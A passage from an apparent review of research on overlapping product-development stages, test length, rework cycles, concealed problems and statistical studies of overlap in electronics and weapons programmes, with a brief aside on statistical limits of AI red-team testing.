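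The manager can avoid this by setting the acceptable number of remaining faults in advance. Qian shows that much the same method then finds the cheapest plan that meets the target. A higher cost of delay can then still lead to more overlap, but it cannot lower the quality of the product.

### Tests that come in rounds

The phone model suits tests that find a steady stream of small faults. Qian built a second model for tests that need a new prototype each time and produce results in batches. In this model, each round of testing finds a share *p* of the remaining faults, so *x* rounds leave a share (1 − *p*)^*x* of the original faults. The best time to start the next stage is immediately after a round ends, because waiting partway through the next round would bring no new information.

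Qian applied this model to a refrigerator project with four stages. Missing an early fault was much more expensive than missing a late one.

| Stage | Faults introduced | Share found per round | Cost of a missed fault | Rounds the company ran | Rounds in the model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 47 | 40% | $20,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Industrial design | 120 | 52% | $10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Detail design | 420 | 70% | $5,000 | 2 | 4 |
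| Mould fabrication | 259 | 75% | $3,500 | 3 | 2 |

The recommended plan moves testing to the earlier stages, as in the phone case. In the model, this plan would leave about 49 faults instead of 80 and finish in 189 days instead of 190. Qian calculated that the net benefit of testing and overlap would rise from about $2.7 million to $3.0 million. The company did not run the project again to check these predictions.

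The best number of concept-test rounds is sensitive to errors in the cost estimates, although Qian describes the best plan as fairly insensitive to them. If the cost of delay is 25% higher than estimated, the best number of rounds drops from six to three. Profit has two peaks as the number of concept rounds rises, so a modest error can move the best plan from one peak to the other.

### Which tests to run, and how many at once

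Besides the length of testing, a manager has to choose the kind of test. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, modelled the timing, number and fidelity of tests. A high-fidelity test, such as one on a full working prototype, uncovers most of the problems that exist at that point, while a cheap low-fidelity test uncovers fewer. In a simple form of the model, the best number of tests is

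√(avoidable cost / cost of one test),

where the avoidable cost is the part of the redesign bill that earlier discovery could save. For example, if $90,000 is avoidable and a test costs $10,000, the team should run three tests. If computer simulation reduces the cost of a test to $2,500, it should run six.

The choice between a few good tests and many cheap ones depends on whether the cheap tests find different problems. Suppose a $10,000 test finds 90% of the problems and a $3,000 test finds 60%. Three of the cheaper tests cost $9,000, and if they work independently, together they miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the problems. If all three find the same 60%, they still miss 40%. Thomke and Bell therefore recommend a few high-fidelity tests when each test refines the one before, and suggest that more of the cheaper tests may be better when they find problems independently.

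Tests can also run at the same time as each other, which is separate from overlapping design and testing. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, studied a designer looking for the right one among several candidate designs. Testing them all at once is quick, but testing them one after another lets the designer stop as soon as one works.

Suppose there are 12 candidates for a door lock, all equally likely to be the right one. Each test costs $1,000, and the delay from each round of testing costs $2,000. Testing all 12 together costs $14,000. On average, testing them one at a time costs $19,500 and takes six or seven rounds. The best plan in the model is to test six, then four if none of those works, then the last two. It costs about $11,700 on average and usually takes one or two rounds.

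If tests become cheaper, batches should grow. Drug companies used to make and test five or ten compounds at a time, but when new methods greatly reduced the cost of each compound, they began testing hundreds or thousands together. If tests become faster, batches should shrink, because waiting for one result before choosing the next test no longer takes much time. Loch and colleagues gave computer simulation in the car industry as an example. A company whose tests have become both cheaper and faster may therefore need larger or smaller batches, depending on which change is greater.

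According to the paper's 2001 abstract, test errors make parallel testing less attractive. The 1999 draft had the opposite conclusion. Its reasoning was that designers learn less from each round of unreliable tests, so they need more rounds and the delay costs more. The same model, or a closely related one, led to both conclusions, so it gives managers little guidance when tests are unreliable.

The structure of the product also affects how much testing it needs. If a door has three possible latches and two possible locks that work independently, five tests cover all the options. If the latch and lock affect each other, the designer has to test all six combinations. A product with ten parts and three options for each needs 30 tests if the parts work independently, but 59,049 if they all affect each other.

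Running tests in parallel can be an alternative to overlap. If the phone company had run its design evaluation tests in parallel and found faults twice as fast, 6 days of testing would have left the same 3.3 faults as 12 days did. The suppliers could then have started 6 days sooner without relying on preliminary information. Full overlap saves more time, 9.8 days, but parallel testing involves no rework.

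### When faults are not alike

Qian gives every fault that reaches buyers the same cost, $3,000. This figure comes from service records and is the cost of repairing one phone, multiplied by the number of phones that buyers returned and divided by the number of different faults reported. It leaves out buyers who put up with a fault or switched to another brand. It would also give a faint buzz the same weight as a battery that catches fire. Qian's defense of the constant is that the company's records break every change down into single dimensions. This makes the faults similar in the work needed to correct a drawing, but not in the harm they do to a buyer.

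If delay costs $1,000 a day, the model's best time to stop testing is when 35 faults are left, but nobody knows which faults those will be. If one of them could injure someone, the average cost of a fault is a poor guide. Raising *c_q* can allow for this, but each tenfold increase adds ln(10)/0.02, or about 115 working days, to the system tests, which is more than the 90 days the company spent on them in total. At $300,000 a fault, the tests would last about 56 weeks.

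### Whether more testing always finds more

Even a test that long would help only if testers kept finding faults at the assumed rate. In the model, each extra day of testing removes the same share of the remaining faults, so a manager can bring the number of faults as close to zero as time allows.

The company's weekly records were less regular than the fitted curve. The engineers made 12, 6 and 11 modifications in weeks four, five and six of the system tests, then 48 in week seven. At the end of week six, 115 of the eventual 261 modifications were still to come. A few large problems may account for the jump, since one discovery can lead to changes in many dimensions, but a manager who took the three quiet weeks as a sign that few faults remained and stopped testing would have missed them.

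The last two weeks of testing are also hard to interpret. The engineers made only five modifications, while the curve predicts about 14. Perhaps few faults remained, or perhaps the tests could no longer find the ones that did. The estimate of 321 initial faults is based on what the tests found, so it excludes any fault that these tests could never detect. For example, if a hinge breaks after two years of use and no test wears it out, that fault is in neither the 321 nor the 53.

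Work on testing AI systems has the same difficulty. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers testers who look for attacks that get past a system's defences, and developers who repair each weakness the testers find. It proves that testing eventually finds every weakness if there are finitely many and each one always has at least some minimum chance of being found in the next round. Qian's curve relies on a similar assumption. If the testers' methods can never reveal a particular weakness, the guarantee fails, however long they continue.

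*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops another rule for when to stop testing. The developer tests the system on independent inputs until the chance of finding a previously unseen type of failure is below a chosen limit, at a chosen level of confidence. The rule requires test inputs that resemble those the system will receive in use, and a reliable way to recognise a failure and tell whether it is new, but no estimate of how many faults are left.

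Very rare failures are a problem for any such rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a test can give when it finds nothing wrong. A modest set of test questions is enough for common harms, but below a certain rate of harm, no fixed set of feasible size is enough. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

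A longer test may not help much in finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million independent trials, a tester needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 10,000 trials a day, a 12-day test has an 11% chance of finding it and an 18-day test has a 16% chance. In Qian's model of the phone tests, extending the test from 12 to 18 days raises the share of faults found from 94% to 98%.

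## Simulations of errors that stay hidden

The formulas for overlap and test length assume that faults arrive at a fixed rate and that tests find a fixed share of them, however badly the project is going. In practice, people on a late project may test less carefully, which lets more faults through and makes the project later still. Researchers simulate loops like this, often using system dynamics, which represents a project as pools of work and computes the flows between them week by week.

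### The rework cycle

*The rework cycle*, a series of three articles by Cooper (1993), described a structure that many such models share. Cooper's consulting firm first built it for a ship design project at the contractor Litton and later applied it to more than 60 projects.

Every task starts in a pool of work to be done. Staff complete tasks at a pace that depends on their number and productivity. Cooper calls the share of tasks they do correctly, *q*, the quality of the work. The other tasks contain errors that nobody has noticed, and they go into a pool of undiscovered rework, although they are listed as finished in the project's reports. Months or even years later, a test or a downstream team exposes the errors, and the tasks move to a pool of known rework. Staff then do them again, and some go wrong a second time. "Rework" here covers any task that someone has to repeat, including the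 correction of a team's own errors.

If *q* stays constant and every error eventually comes to light, the total work is

1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

times the original amount. With a quality of 0.2, a team in effect does the job five times. In the projects that Cooper analysed, quality ranged from 0.9 to less than 0.1. Commercial software needed the least rework, while military aerospace projects typically went through at least four full rounds of it. Cooper acknowledges that managers seldom call in consultants for easy projects, so the true range probably extends further towards high quality.

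Undiscovered rework causes most of its damage by spreading to later stages. Suppose 20 of a stage's 100 tasks are flawed, and each flaw spoils two tasks in the next stage. If the team tests before releasing its work and the test catches half the flaws, the other ten get through and spoil 20 later tasks. If the team releases its work before the test, all 20 flaws get through and spoil 40. The test then exposes ten of the flaws, and the next stage has to redo the 20 tasks they spoiled.

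If the next stage correctly redoes every task that needs rework, 20 flawed tasks stay hidden on either schedule. This agrees with Qian's model, in which overlap added rework but no escaped faults. In Cooper's cycle, however, repeated work can also be flawed. If one in five of the redone tasks is flawed, releasing early leaves 24 flawed tasks in the next stage instead of 20.

### Why projects stall near the end

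Hidden errors also make progress reports misleading. Suppose a team plans to complete 100 tasks in ten weeks, at ten a week. Three in ten are flawed, and the team discovers each flaw five weeks after making it. This delay is half the planned duration, in the middle of the range Cooper found typical. The team finishes all 100 tasks before it corrects any flaws.

| End of week | Reported as complete | Really complete |
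|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 85% | 70% |
| 12 | 97% | 83% |
| 15 | 97% | 89% |
| 20 | 99% | 96% |

The reported figure stays at 97% from week 12 to week 16, because each week the team corrects three tasks and three more flaws appear. Extra staff would not help, since the team already has spare time and is waiting for someone to find the remaining flaws.

One of Cooper's clients had a 1,000-person project that seemed about 70% complete. A year later it still seemed about 70% complete, and the client called that year the "Lost Year". Cooper estimated that the project had really gone from about 30% to 60%. People had done a great deal of work, but they had found errors in tasks that had been reported as finished.

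Another client had encouraged its engineers to nearly finish their work before anyone tested the integrated prototype. On Cooper's advice, it began testing much more and much earlier. Testing cost more, but the total time and cost fell significantly, and launch dates became more dependable. In Cooper's simulations, finding errors sooner shortens a project most when quality is neither very high nor very low. There are few errors to find when quality is very high, and corrections are as likely to be wrong as the original work when it is very low. In the second case, the team should improve how it works before adding tests.

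### Overlap when the tests get worse

In *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*, Ford and Sterman (1997) gave each phase of a simulated project its own rework cycle and linked the phases. Staff check each finished task but miss some flawed ones. The next phase builds on these flawed tasks and may later send them back. People from both phases must then agree on what to do before anyone can redo the work.

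In this model, adding staff speeds up checking only up to a limit. If *C* tasks are waiting for a check and each check takes *T* weeks on average, testers can check at most *C*/*T* tasks a week, however many of them there are. With 40 tasks waiting and two-week checks, the limit is 20 tasks a week.

To represent overlap, Ford and Sterman asked people how much of their phase's work they could do once the previous phase had released a given share of its own. At a semiconductor company, a marketing representative and the product architect thought the chip designers could start when few specifications were ready, while the design manager and a designer thought most specifications had to be ready first. This disagreement had caused conflict and delay in earlier projects.

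Ford and Sterman fitted the model to the records of one of the company's chip projects, which they call Python. They measured progress on the design in inches of printed code, because the company kept the number of lines confidential. On average across four phases, the simulated curves accounted for 99% of the variation in recorded progress, and the typical error was 13% of the mean. The 99% is limited evidence of a good fit, because any two curves that climb from zero to 100% over the same period tend to correlate closely. The last phase had only six data points and an error of 21%.

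Managers planned to finish the Python chip in 39 weeks, but it was 73% complete by then and took 69 weeks. Another of the company's chips, Rattlesnake, seemed to be 79% complete at its 34-week deadline but took 81 weeks, because tests of the first and second prototypes each led to a redesign. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes this as a common pattern, in which a project seems almost finished on schedule and then takes about twice as long as planned.

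Ford and Sterman then used the fitted model to simulate a 50% increase in overlap, so that a phase could do 75% of its work at a point where it could previously have done half. The project took 22% less time. A further increase of the same size saved only another 6%, and beyond that there was almost no gain. The total amount of work also fell, from 155% of the project's original scope to 127%. They attribute this to errors being found later, after downstream phases have done much of the work that contains them. But the flawed work still in the product at release rose from 5% of the project's scope to 6.7%, which a manager who looked only at the schedule and the amount of rework would have missed.

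The rise in flaws depends partly on Ford and Sterman's assumption that people become less likely to detect flaws as overlap increases. They based this on interviews in which engineers said they tested less thoroughly when schedules were compressed. One engineer said that the team had put off its analysis of possible failures until the second prototype because it had no time for it on the first. Qian found no extra escaped faults, but had assumed that tests work equally well on either schedule. So whether overlap causes escaped faults depends largely on whether it weakens the tests, and neither model can show whether it does.

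The fit to Python shows that overlap, imperfect checks and late discovery are enough to produce a delay of this kind, even with ample staff. It cannot show how many late projects have the same cause. Python also had staffing problems, which the 2003 simulation leaves out, and a model with a different mechanism might have fitted the project's records equally well.

### Problems that people already know about

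Some errors stay hidden because the people who find them say nothing. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) is named after the weekly meetings of project leaders at a defence contractor. Each leader knew that their own part was behind schedule and hoped that someone else would have to admit to a delay first. The schedule would then slip for everyone, giving the others time to catch up without taking any blame.

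People also kept quiet for more ordinary reasons. Design engineers at an electronics company delayed reporting problems because each report meant a lot of paperwork. A manager at a car maker described an unwritten rule that engineers should not mention a problem until they had solved it.

In the simulation, people who conceal a problem approve a task they know is flawed and pass it on. This affects the next phase just as if the check had missed the flaw. Ford and Sterman compared a version of Python in which nobody concealed anything with one in which staff concealed every problem they found before the final tests.

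| | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 62 weeks | 77 weeks |
| Total work, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Flawed work in the released product | about 1% | 6.8% |
| Time saved by 50% more overlap | almost 30 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Flawed work after 50% more overlap | 1.4% | 9.8% |

For most of the original schedule, the project with concealment appears to be ahead. Then the final tests begin to expose the problems, and reported progress falls for ten weeks. Concealment does more harm when phases overlap more, because other people have built more on the flawed work before the flaws are found. Concealment therefore removes much of the time savings that overlap would have produced.

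To match Python's records, Ford and Sterman estimated that staff had concealed half the problems they found. They considered this realistic, and their fieldwork suggested that the share is often higher, but they did not count concealed problems directly. The simulated final tests also catch every error that testing can reveal. The flaws that remain are mostly in the product's definition, so a chip can meet its specification and still not be what the customer needed.

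Ford and Sterman compare the managers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does so. If all the managers keep quiet, the schedule stays the same and nobody is blamed. A manager who exposes a colleague's problem gains time, while the colleague takes the blame. If they all reveal everything, they are all in trouble. People who expect to work together again have good reason to protect one another, so the silence can last for years. Better training would not remove this incentive. Ford and Sterman suggest rewarding people who disclose problems early and using shared computer models that make conflicts visible to everyone. When Boeing's engineers designed an aircraft with such models, the software showed where two systems would occupy the same space.

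Managers can add to the problem when they react to a delay. *The $2,000 hour* (Cooper, 1994) identifies the usual responses as more overtime, more pressure and rapid hiring, all of which can delay a project further. People who work long hours get less done per hour and make more mistakes, which add to the pool of undiscovered rework.

### Own errors and upstream changes

A team may have to redo a task because it made a mistake or because the information it relied on has changed. Lin, Chai and colleagues (2008) separated these two kinds of rework in a simulation of overlapping, interdependent stages, and called the second kind "corruption". Altering a mould that a supplier had already cut for the whistling phone would be an example of corruption.

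The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More careful work reduces a team's own errors but does not help a toolmaker who has perfectly followed an outdated drawing. That toolmaker needs to start later or hear about changes sooner. Lin and colleagues checked their model against data from a mobile phone project and used it to choose policies for similar projects at the same company. The company adopted these policies, and its projects improved markedly. That improvement is stronger evidence for the model than a fit to past records, although it may have had other causes.

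A refrigerator project in Lin's thesis shows how much work can be spoiled when toolmakers learn of design changes late. The toolmakers started work on day 22 of a 48-day period of testing and corrections, and heard nothing more until the drawings were final, when they received about 100 changes at once. The changes spoiled 30% of the 44-day tooling job, or about 13 of the 27 days' work the toolmakers had done. The designers had known about many of the changes for weeks. Lin calculated that two extra meetings, on days 30 and 39, would have roughly doubled the gain from overlapping the stages, from $87,000 to $179,000.

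### Teams that undo each other's work

Large projects may have dozens of teams whose designs all affect one another. Braha, Klein and colleagues (2003), in *A Complex Systems Perspective on Concurrent Engineering*, give the example of the 767-F redesign at Boeing, which was a leader in concurrent engineering at the time. Changes and rework took up roughly half of the labour budget, and engineers had to revisit 25% to 30% of their design decisions. Some changes went through as many as 15 rounds before all the parts of the design were consistent.

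*Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier, 2003) studied why coordination becomes harder as projects grow. An invented example shows how a project can fail to settle even if nobody makes a mistake. Several teams each design one part, and the parts must all fit into the same housing. Each team makes its own part 0.1 mm smaller than its ideal size for every millimetre that another part is too large, and 0.1 mm larger for every millimetre that another part is too small. All the parts start 1 mm too large, and all the teams update their drawings at the same time.

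With six teams, each responds to five others. The parts become 0.5 mm too small, then 0.25 mm too large, and soon settle. With 12 teams, each responds to 11 others, so the parts become 1.1 mm too small, then 1.2 mm too large, then 1.3 mm too small. The corrections keep growing, although every team responds correctly to the latest drawings it has. If the 12 teams took turns and always used the current drawings, the design would settle.

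In a companion paper that Braha and colleagues introduce, the same three researchers modelled a project with many interdependent components. Each component has a single best design on its own, but the whole system may have many designs that no team can improve by changing only its own part. The teams may keep going back and forth, or settle on a design that performs poorly. The researchers recommend dividing the product into modules, so that fewer parts depend on one another, and having designers cooperate more. They also found that teams willing to give up the last few percent of performance in their own components can finish the whole design much sooner.

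Testing one component at a time gives little protection against this kind of failure. A part may pass its test and then need to change because another team has responded to an earlier version of it.

### How one busy year can lower quality for good

Projects can also affect each other through the people they share. Black examined this in a 2000 simulation, after three months of fieldwork at a manufacturer in the American Midwest. The company launched new products every year and took two years to develop them, so its engineers always had one set of products in the first year of development and another in the second. They kept finding problems in the last months before a launch, even after the company improved its development process and hired more engineers.

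In the simulation, the company designs 700 parts for each launch. Engineers are three times as likely to make an error if they design a part in the final year. Managers assign engineers first to the products closest to launch, and only those left over work on the next set.

Black then increased the workload for a single year. If the increase was more than about 40%, the engineers spent so much time on the oversized launch that they neglected the early design of the next set of parts. They had to design more of those parts in the final year, when they made more errors, and correcting the errors took time from the set after that. Quality continued to fall even after the workload returned to normal. Eventually the engineers did no early design, and only 86% of parts reached the market without errors, compared with almost 100% before the busy year. The company gradually recovered if it stayed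 above a tipping point of about 75% of parts designed in the first year, but otherwise fell further behind with each launch.

| Policy | Parts without errors after a large one-year increase in work |
|---|---|
| Products nearest launch come first | Falls to 86% and stays there |
| The same, with a full prototype eight months before launch | Settles at about 87% |
| The same, with the prototype four months before launch | Settles at about 88% |
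| Engineers fix only a fifth of the problems found | Falls to 81%, then rises to 89% within ten years |
| One engineer does nothing but test | Recovers, but only to 96% |
| Testing comes last | Falls to 75%, then recovers to 99% after five more launches |

Adding a second full-time tester sent the simulated company back into permanent decline, because the two testers found so many problems that repairs took up everyone else's time. When there was only one tester, some problems went unnoticed, which left engineers free to start on the next products.

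The same reasoning explains why quality recovered when testing came last. Engineers who did not test found no problems to fix, so they went back to early design, where they made fewer errors. Meanwhile, customers received the undetected faults. Black does not recommend this policy. The result shows that managers can reach a target of zero known problems either by fixing faults or by not looking for them.

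Postponing unfinished parts to the next launch did not help, because the backlog kept growing. Canceling any part that engineers had not designed by 12 months before launch did work. The company launched fewer parts that year, but quality stayed at 99.9% and the following launches returned to full size. When managers waited until six months before launch to cancel, the company never fully recovered.

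Black's interviews fit this account. Engineers complained of late changes and too few resources for testing, and one team said that the current year's products were the only priority. But the interviews come from one company, and the percentages depend on Black's choice of workload, staffing and error rates. The simulation shows that a single busy year can trap a company in late testing, but not how many companies are trapped this way.

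Black also assumed that the faults reaching customers were cosmetic or slightly reduced the product's performance, and that none was dangerous. If an untested fault could injure someone, a company could not accept several years of poor launches while its engineers caught up.

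## Statistical comparisons of many projects

Simulation results depend on the model's equations, so researchers have also used company records or questionnaires to compare dozens of real projects at a time. They look at whether projects with more overlap finished sooner, cost more or needed more rework. The findings differ between industries. They also share a weakness, because managers chose how much to overlap and their reasons may also have affected the outcomes.

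### Electronics and computers

In Loch and Terwiesch's model, overlap saves more time when the upstream team resolves its uncertainty early. They tested this idea in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999) with regressions on 140 completed projects from several electronics industries around the world. Overlap was associated with shorter completion times, and projects gained more from it if they could resolve uncertainty early. The study does not show that overlap is useless when uncertainty lasts.

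By the same reasoning, overlap should save less time when the upstream stage is a test whose most important results come late, as they might in an AI model's safety evaluation.

Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995), in *Accelerating adaptive processes*, collected data on 72 projects at 36 computer companies in several countries, one major and one minor project from each company. They sent researchers to the companies to check the answers to a long questionnaire. The study compared two ways of speeding up development. In "compression", the team treats a project as a series of known steps and speeds them up, for example by overlapping them, involving suppliers or using computer-aided design. In the "experiential" approach, the team expects to have to find its way, so it relies on repeated redesign, extensive testing, frequent milestones and a powerful project leader.

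Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that overlapping stages was associated with faster development only in mature segments of the computer industry. Repeated redesign and extensive testing were also associated with faster development, but planning and bonuses for meeting the schedule were not. If teams in an uncertain market learn by building and testing, more testing can shorten a project even though each test takes time.

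Later studies support the testing result more strongly than the redesign result. *Managerial Decision Making in Project Acceleration*, by Cankurtaran, Langerak and Hultink, summarises many of these studies, including Callahan and Moretton (2001) and Kessler and Chakrabarti (1999).

| Study | Repeated redesign | Extensive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhardt and Tabrizi | Faster | Faster |
| Terwiesch and Loch | Slower | Faster where uncertainty lasted; no clear effect where it resolved early |
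| Callahan and Moretton | Faster only on projects with little experience behind them | Faster only on projects with little experience behind them |
| Kessler and Chakrabarti | – | Faster for radical products, slower for incremental ones |

In the last three studies, testing helped most when the team knew least about what it was building. But part of the apparent benefit may come from how researchers measure testing. Cankurtaran and colleagues, following Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, define the amount of testing as the percentage of development time that a team spends on it. If two teams each test for four months, but one finishes in 12 months and the other in 20, the faster team has spent 33% of its time on testing and the slower team 20%. Testing then seems to go with speed, even though both teams tested for the same length of time.

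Cankurtaran and colleagues also list eight studies of overlap itself. Six found that it was associated with faster development, and two found no significant effect. The studies disagree about when overlap works best. One from 2005 found it less effective when the technology was uncertain, as Eisenhardt and Tabrizi would expect, but another from 2001 found that the novelty of the technology made no significant difference.

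Internet software is a further complication because overlap seemed to work well in this young, unpredictable industry. MacCormack and colleagues, in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, studied 29 completed projects and found that flexible development was associated with better performance. Flexible teams overlapped their stages heavily and built prototypes early. Overlap may have worked because software is easy to change, which makes its sensitivity low. These projects also combined overlap with early feedback, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

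Terwiesch and Loch used completion time as their outcome measure, as did Eisenhardt and Tabrizi. A product that reached the market early with several faults that testing had missed would therefore count in favor of the practices its team used.

### Where the rework happens

Mitchell and Nault (2007), in *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty, and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design*, studied rework directly. They surveyed 120 projects in healthcare and telecommunications in which an organisation redesigned the way it worked (the upstream stage) while developing the information technology to support the new process (the downstream stage).

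Rework in either stage significantly increased delay in the downstream stage, and downstream delay significantly increased the delay of the whole project. Upstream rework had no direct effect on project delay.

This could happen at a hospital that is changing how it admits patients. If the planners revise the admission process before the programmers reach that part of the software, the planners have extra work, but the launch date need not move. If the programmers have already built the admission screens, they have to rebuild them. The software is finished last, so they have no later stage in which to make up the lost time.

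Upstream rework therefore delays a project by delaying the people downstream. Downstream delay almost by definition delays the project, since the project can't end before its last stage does. The result on what reduced the rework is more informative.

Mitchell and Nault found that joint planning, in which the two groups fitted their strategies together and people from different functions took part, reduced downstream rework. Organisations with little experience of such projects had more upstream rework, but they did not have more downstream rework or do less joint planning. Mitchell and Nault conclude that managers have some control over delay, because they can arrange joint planning even when they can't avoid being new to the work. Lin's estimate that a day's consultation with toolmakers would prevent about 13 design changes is consistent with this conclusion.

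These results rely on survey respondents' memories, which can distort them in either direction. Random errors weaken the measured relationship, so if half the variation in reported rework were error, a true correlation of 0.5 between rework and delay would appear as about 0.35. Errors can also strengthen the relationship when people's memories are influenced by knowing the outcome. A manager who knows that a project finished late may remember more rework than there was, because rework explains the delay, and may also remember the planning as worse than it was.

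Recall errors could partly explain the contrast between the two stages. People may remember upstream rework less accurately because it happens earlier, and measuring a cause poorly tends to make its effect look weaker. But the reports of upstream rework can't have been all noise, since they still predicted downstream delay.

### Weapons programmes

Military programmes have better records. They also often start producing a weapon while still testing it, which is a direct case of acting before test results are in. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, examined 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s.

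Glass measured overlap as the share of initial operational testing that remained when the Department of Defense approved the first production. In these tests, troops use the weapon under realistic field conditions. If the tests last 20 months and approval comes after 15, the overlap is 25%. Glass compared this figure with the delay in bringing the weapon into service and with the growth in unit cost, excluding the effects of inflation and of changes in the number ordered.

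| Testing left when production began | Programmes | Average unit cost, as a share of the original estimate | Average delay, as a share of the planned programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 4 | 288% | 50% |
| 33% to 66% | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Less than 33% | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Costs rose more in the programmes with more overlap, but the correlation was only 0.38, so overlap accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. With so few programmes, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.76, which is consistent with either a strong relationship or none. The Copperhead artillery shell also has a large influence on the results. It ended up costing more than five times the original estimate, and without it the average for the high-overlap group falls from 288% to 208%, below that of the middle group.

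Overlap had almost no relationship with delay. Glass reports a correlation of 0.12, but the figures for the 14 programmes give −0.12, meaning slightly less delay with more overlap. Either value is too close to zero to matter in a sample of this size. The CH-53 helicopter had the longest relative delay even though it had no overlap. The Patriot missile had one of the shorter relative delays, with 83% of its testing still to come.

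Overlap may still have saved time even though Glass found no relationship between overlap and delay. Glass measured delay against each programme's own plan, and an overlapped plan is usually shorter. Suppose a weapon is planned to take 80 months with sequential stages and takes 88, while with overlapped stages it is planned to take 60 months and takes 75. The overlapped programme has a delay of 25%, compared with 10%, but delivers the weapon 13 months sooner.

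The sample also makes overlap look safer than it is, because it includes only weapons that the armed forces went on to deploy and so leaves out some of the worst outcomes. The Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, for example, went into production well before its tests were complete. The tests then raised doubts about whether it worked, especially at long range, and the programme ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns.

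Glass also describes a 1977 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The review covered 62 programmes from 1940 to 1977 and found no correlation between overlap and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. The board did not publish detailed data or definitions, so the result is hard to check.

In *Cost Implications of Design/Build Concurrency* (*Defense AR Journal*, 2011), Birchler, Christle and Groo used more careful cost figures than earlier researchers. They defined overlap as the share of research, development and testing money authorised in years when the programme also received production money. They began with 43 mature programmes and kept the 28 for which they could correct the original cost estimate for changes in the number bought. The correction is needed because unit costs normally fall as a factory gains experience, so a cut in the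 order raises the average cost even if nothing goes wrong.

Officials had suggested that costs would grow least with a moderate amount of overlap, so Birchler and colleagues fitted a curve that could take this shape. For planned overlap, the curve explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth after adjustment for the number of terms in the equation. Much of the curvature was due to a single programme, and excluding it reduced the figure to 2%. For the overlap that actually occurred, the curve explained none of the variation in cost growth.

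One difference stood out once the researchers had set the unusual programme aside. Programmes with less than 30% planned overlap had average cost growth of about 110%, compared with about 50% for the others, which is contrary to the usual fear that overlap raises costs. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers seem to have chosen the 30% boundary after seeing where the fitted curve was high, which makes a chance difference look more convincing.

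Birchler and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by the research organisation RAND that found only a weak correlation between overlap and cost growth. They still suspect that overlap raises costs in particular circumstances, which their data could not identify. If overlap harmed some programmes and helped others, the overall correlation could be just as weak.

### Why managers' choices distort the comparison

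The overlapped and sequential projects that researchers compare are rarely alike in every other way, because managers consider a project's prospects when they decide how much to overlap.

Cankurtaran and colleagues studied this choice in an experiment with 88 product developers at small, medium and large companies in Turkey. Each developer imagined managing the development of a medicine dispenser. Some read that it was a minor improvement on an existing product, and others that it was new to the company and needed extensive changes in manufacturing. They were told to cut development time by either 10% or 40%, then rated how likely they were to use each of ten methods of saving time.

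In an experiment with an imaginary project, developers relied more on compression, which includes overlap, when the product was a minor improvement. They preferred experiential methods for a new kind of product. When the deadline was much tighter, those with the minor improvement relied on compression even more, and those with the new product combined the two approaches. The experiment measured intentions, and compression includes five methods besides overlap. Still, the results suggest that familiarity and time pressure both affect who overlaps, and that they distort statistical comparisons in opposite directions.

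Overlap looks more effective than it is when managers choose it mainly for familiar projects. Suppose 100 easy projects would each take 20 months in sequence and 16 with overlap, while 100 hard ones would each take 30 months in sequence and 32 with overlap. Overlapping all of them would save an average of one month per project. If managers overlap 80 of the easy projects and 20 of the hard ones, the overlapped projects take 19.2 months on average and the sequential ones take 28. A researcher who couldn't tell easy projects from hard ones would credit overlap with saving almost nine months per project.

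Birchler and colleagues found the most cost growth where managers had planned little overlap. Their sample mixed upgrades of existing weapons, such as the CH-47F helicopter, with new designs, such as the F-22 fighter. Managers may have planned more overlap for the upgrades because they trusted the designs. If so, those programmes would have had lower cost growth on any schedule, which could explain the finding.

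Comparisons between projects make overlap look more harmful than it is when managers use it on projects that are already late. Glass notes that programme managers may overlap stages to make up for past delays. Suppose 20 projects are each heading for a 12-month delay and their managers recover four months by overlapping stages, while the managers of punctual projects do not overlap. The overlapped projects finish eight months late and the others finish on time. Overlap then appears to cause an eight-month delay, although it shortened the delay by four months.

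Problems during testing can also create unplanned overlap. For example, if a weapon's operational tests are scheduled to last ten months and production is scheduled to start after eight, the planned overlap is 20%. If problems extend the tests to 16 months and production still starts on the original date, the overlap becomes 50%. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the overlap caused the problems.

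For this reason, planned overlap is a better measure than actual overlap, although it is still affected by the tendency to plan more overlap for easier projects. Birchler and colleagues used both measures and found that the apparent advantage of higher overlap was weaker for actual overlap than for planned overlap, as one would expect if some troubled programmes had ended up with more overlap than planned. With 28 programmes, the difference could also be due to chance.

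Researchers can correct for differences they have recorded. Mitchell and Nault adjusted for a project's scope, its timescale and whether people had expected delays, which deals with part of the problem. The weapons studies corrected their cost figures but did not adjust for how difficult each weapon was to develop. Researchers cannot correct for things a manager knew but nobody wrote down, such as a private doubt about whether a radar would work.

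To collect better evidence, Glass proposed that the Department of Defense also prepare a plan with as little overlap as possible for each high-priority weapon with a great deal of overlap, and update it as development and testing revealed new problems. Analysts could then compare a programme with a low-overlap plan for the same weapon instead of with a different weapon. Preparing the second plan would take substantial effort, and its finishing date would still be an estimate. But the department would have to state in advance how much time it expected overlap to save, which it did not do when it proposed these programmes to Congress.

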